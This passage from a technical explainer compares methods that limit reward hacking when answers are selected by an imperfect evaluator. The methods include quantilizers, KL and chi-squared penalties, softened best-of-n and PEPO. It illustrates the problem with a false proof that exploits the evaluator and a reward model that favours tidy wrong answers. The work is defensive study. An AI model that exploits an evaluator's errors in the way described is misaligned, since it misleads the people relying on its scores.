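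Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a condition for the best κ. As κ increases, average true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true quality and score among the answers the rule selects. The developer should therefore increase κ while the higher-scoring answers in that group still tend to be better, and stop when the covariance reaches zero. They also prove that, for best-of-n, quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so there is only one peak to find. In some cases quality never falls, and in others it falls from the start. In a test where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, the tuned rule improved true reward by about 10% over best-of-n once n reached around 50.

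None of the experiments on the three selection methods for language models (caution, inference-time pessimism and softened best-of-n) trained a policy on the selected answers and then searched again. They therefore don't show how well these methods protect against reward hacking when each round of training changes which answers count as typical.

### A valid proof that looks like an exploit

Suppose a policy attempts a hard theorem. One in 10,000 of its answers is a valid but unusual proof, and another one in 10,000 is a false proof that exploits the evaluator. Both score 0.95, and everything else scores 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns the valid proof 1% of the time, the false one 1% of the time, and a useless answer otherwise. Reducing q to 0.0002 raises the chance of each proof to 50%, and no other value of q makes the valid proof more likely.

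The KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty and softened best-of-n cannot distinguish the two proofs, because they use only an answer's score and its original probability, and the proofs are equal in both. Penalties for unfamiliarity lower the scores of both proofs, because both are unlike the policy's usual work, though they might separate the two by luck. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about a quantilizer that draws only one sample, and so is no more capable than a good person picked at random. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry problems, because both are rare in the original distribution.

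The coverage bound shows that a better rule wouldn't help much. Although the evaluator's typical error here is below 0.01, a policy that always gave the valid proof would have a C of 10,000. At that coverage, no rule can guarantee a loss below about 0.24. Only new evidence can distinguish the proofs. With an exact checker such as Lean, the developer could sample 50,000 answers without a conservative rule, which would only hinder the search, and find a valid proof with a probability above 99%.

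### Choosing how cautious to be

The ideal β in Huang and colleagues' theorem depends on ε and C, and a developer can't calculate either without knowing true quality. HedgeTune, the calibration method of Khalaf and colleagues, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores might come from a stronger and more expensive evaluator, whose errors would then affect the setting.

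Trabucco and colleagues avoid tuning α for each task. They put all values on a common scale and limit how far the average prediction for found designs may exceed the average for recorded ones. The limit is 0.5 for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones. For the caution method on GSM8K, penalty weights between 60% and 80% of the total worked about equally well. But the best weight on the harder sets was 100%, so a weight chosen on easy questions would have been too low for difficult ones.

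A developer can choose a quantilizer's q based on a tolerable rate of harm. That requires knowing how often the original policy does harm, and rare harms are hard to measure. Finding none in 3,000 random replies gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. With q at 0.01, that guarantees only that the quantilizer's rate of harm stays below about 10%.

Most of these methods treat an answer as familiar if the original policy often writes it, but the evaluator may have learned from answers written by other models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that smaller models often train on preference data produced by larger, proprietary models, whose probabilities outsiders can't look up. Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data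 and, after a normalization step, gives each answer the lowest weight that any of them assigns it. Where data is scarce, the policies tend to disagree, so the minimum is low. PEPO's guarantee covers only problems small enough to list every prompt and answer, but the method also improved results for models with up to 34 billion parameters.

### When the error is in familiar data

In the original counting problem, 30% of the policy's solutions give 500 as the final answer, and the reward model scores them higher because they look tidy. A penalty for unfamiliarity would barely lower their scores, because the policy produces these solutions often and the reward model was probably trained on thousands like them.

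A quantilizer that samples from the top half returns the wrong answer, 500, in 60% of cases, and one that samples from the top 30% always returns it. The bound still holds, but it gives no protection here because it allows the top-half quantilizer to return 500 at twice the original rate of 30%. With β at 0.1, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 51% under the chi-squared penalty and 54% under the KL penalty. More cautious settings bring these figures back towards 30% but never below it, because the most cautious version of each rule is the original policy with its original mistakes. To do better, the developer has to correct the evaluator's preference for tidy solutions, which requires examples where someone has worked out that the answer is 400.
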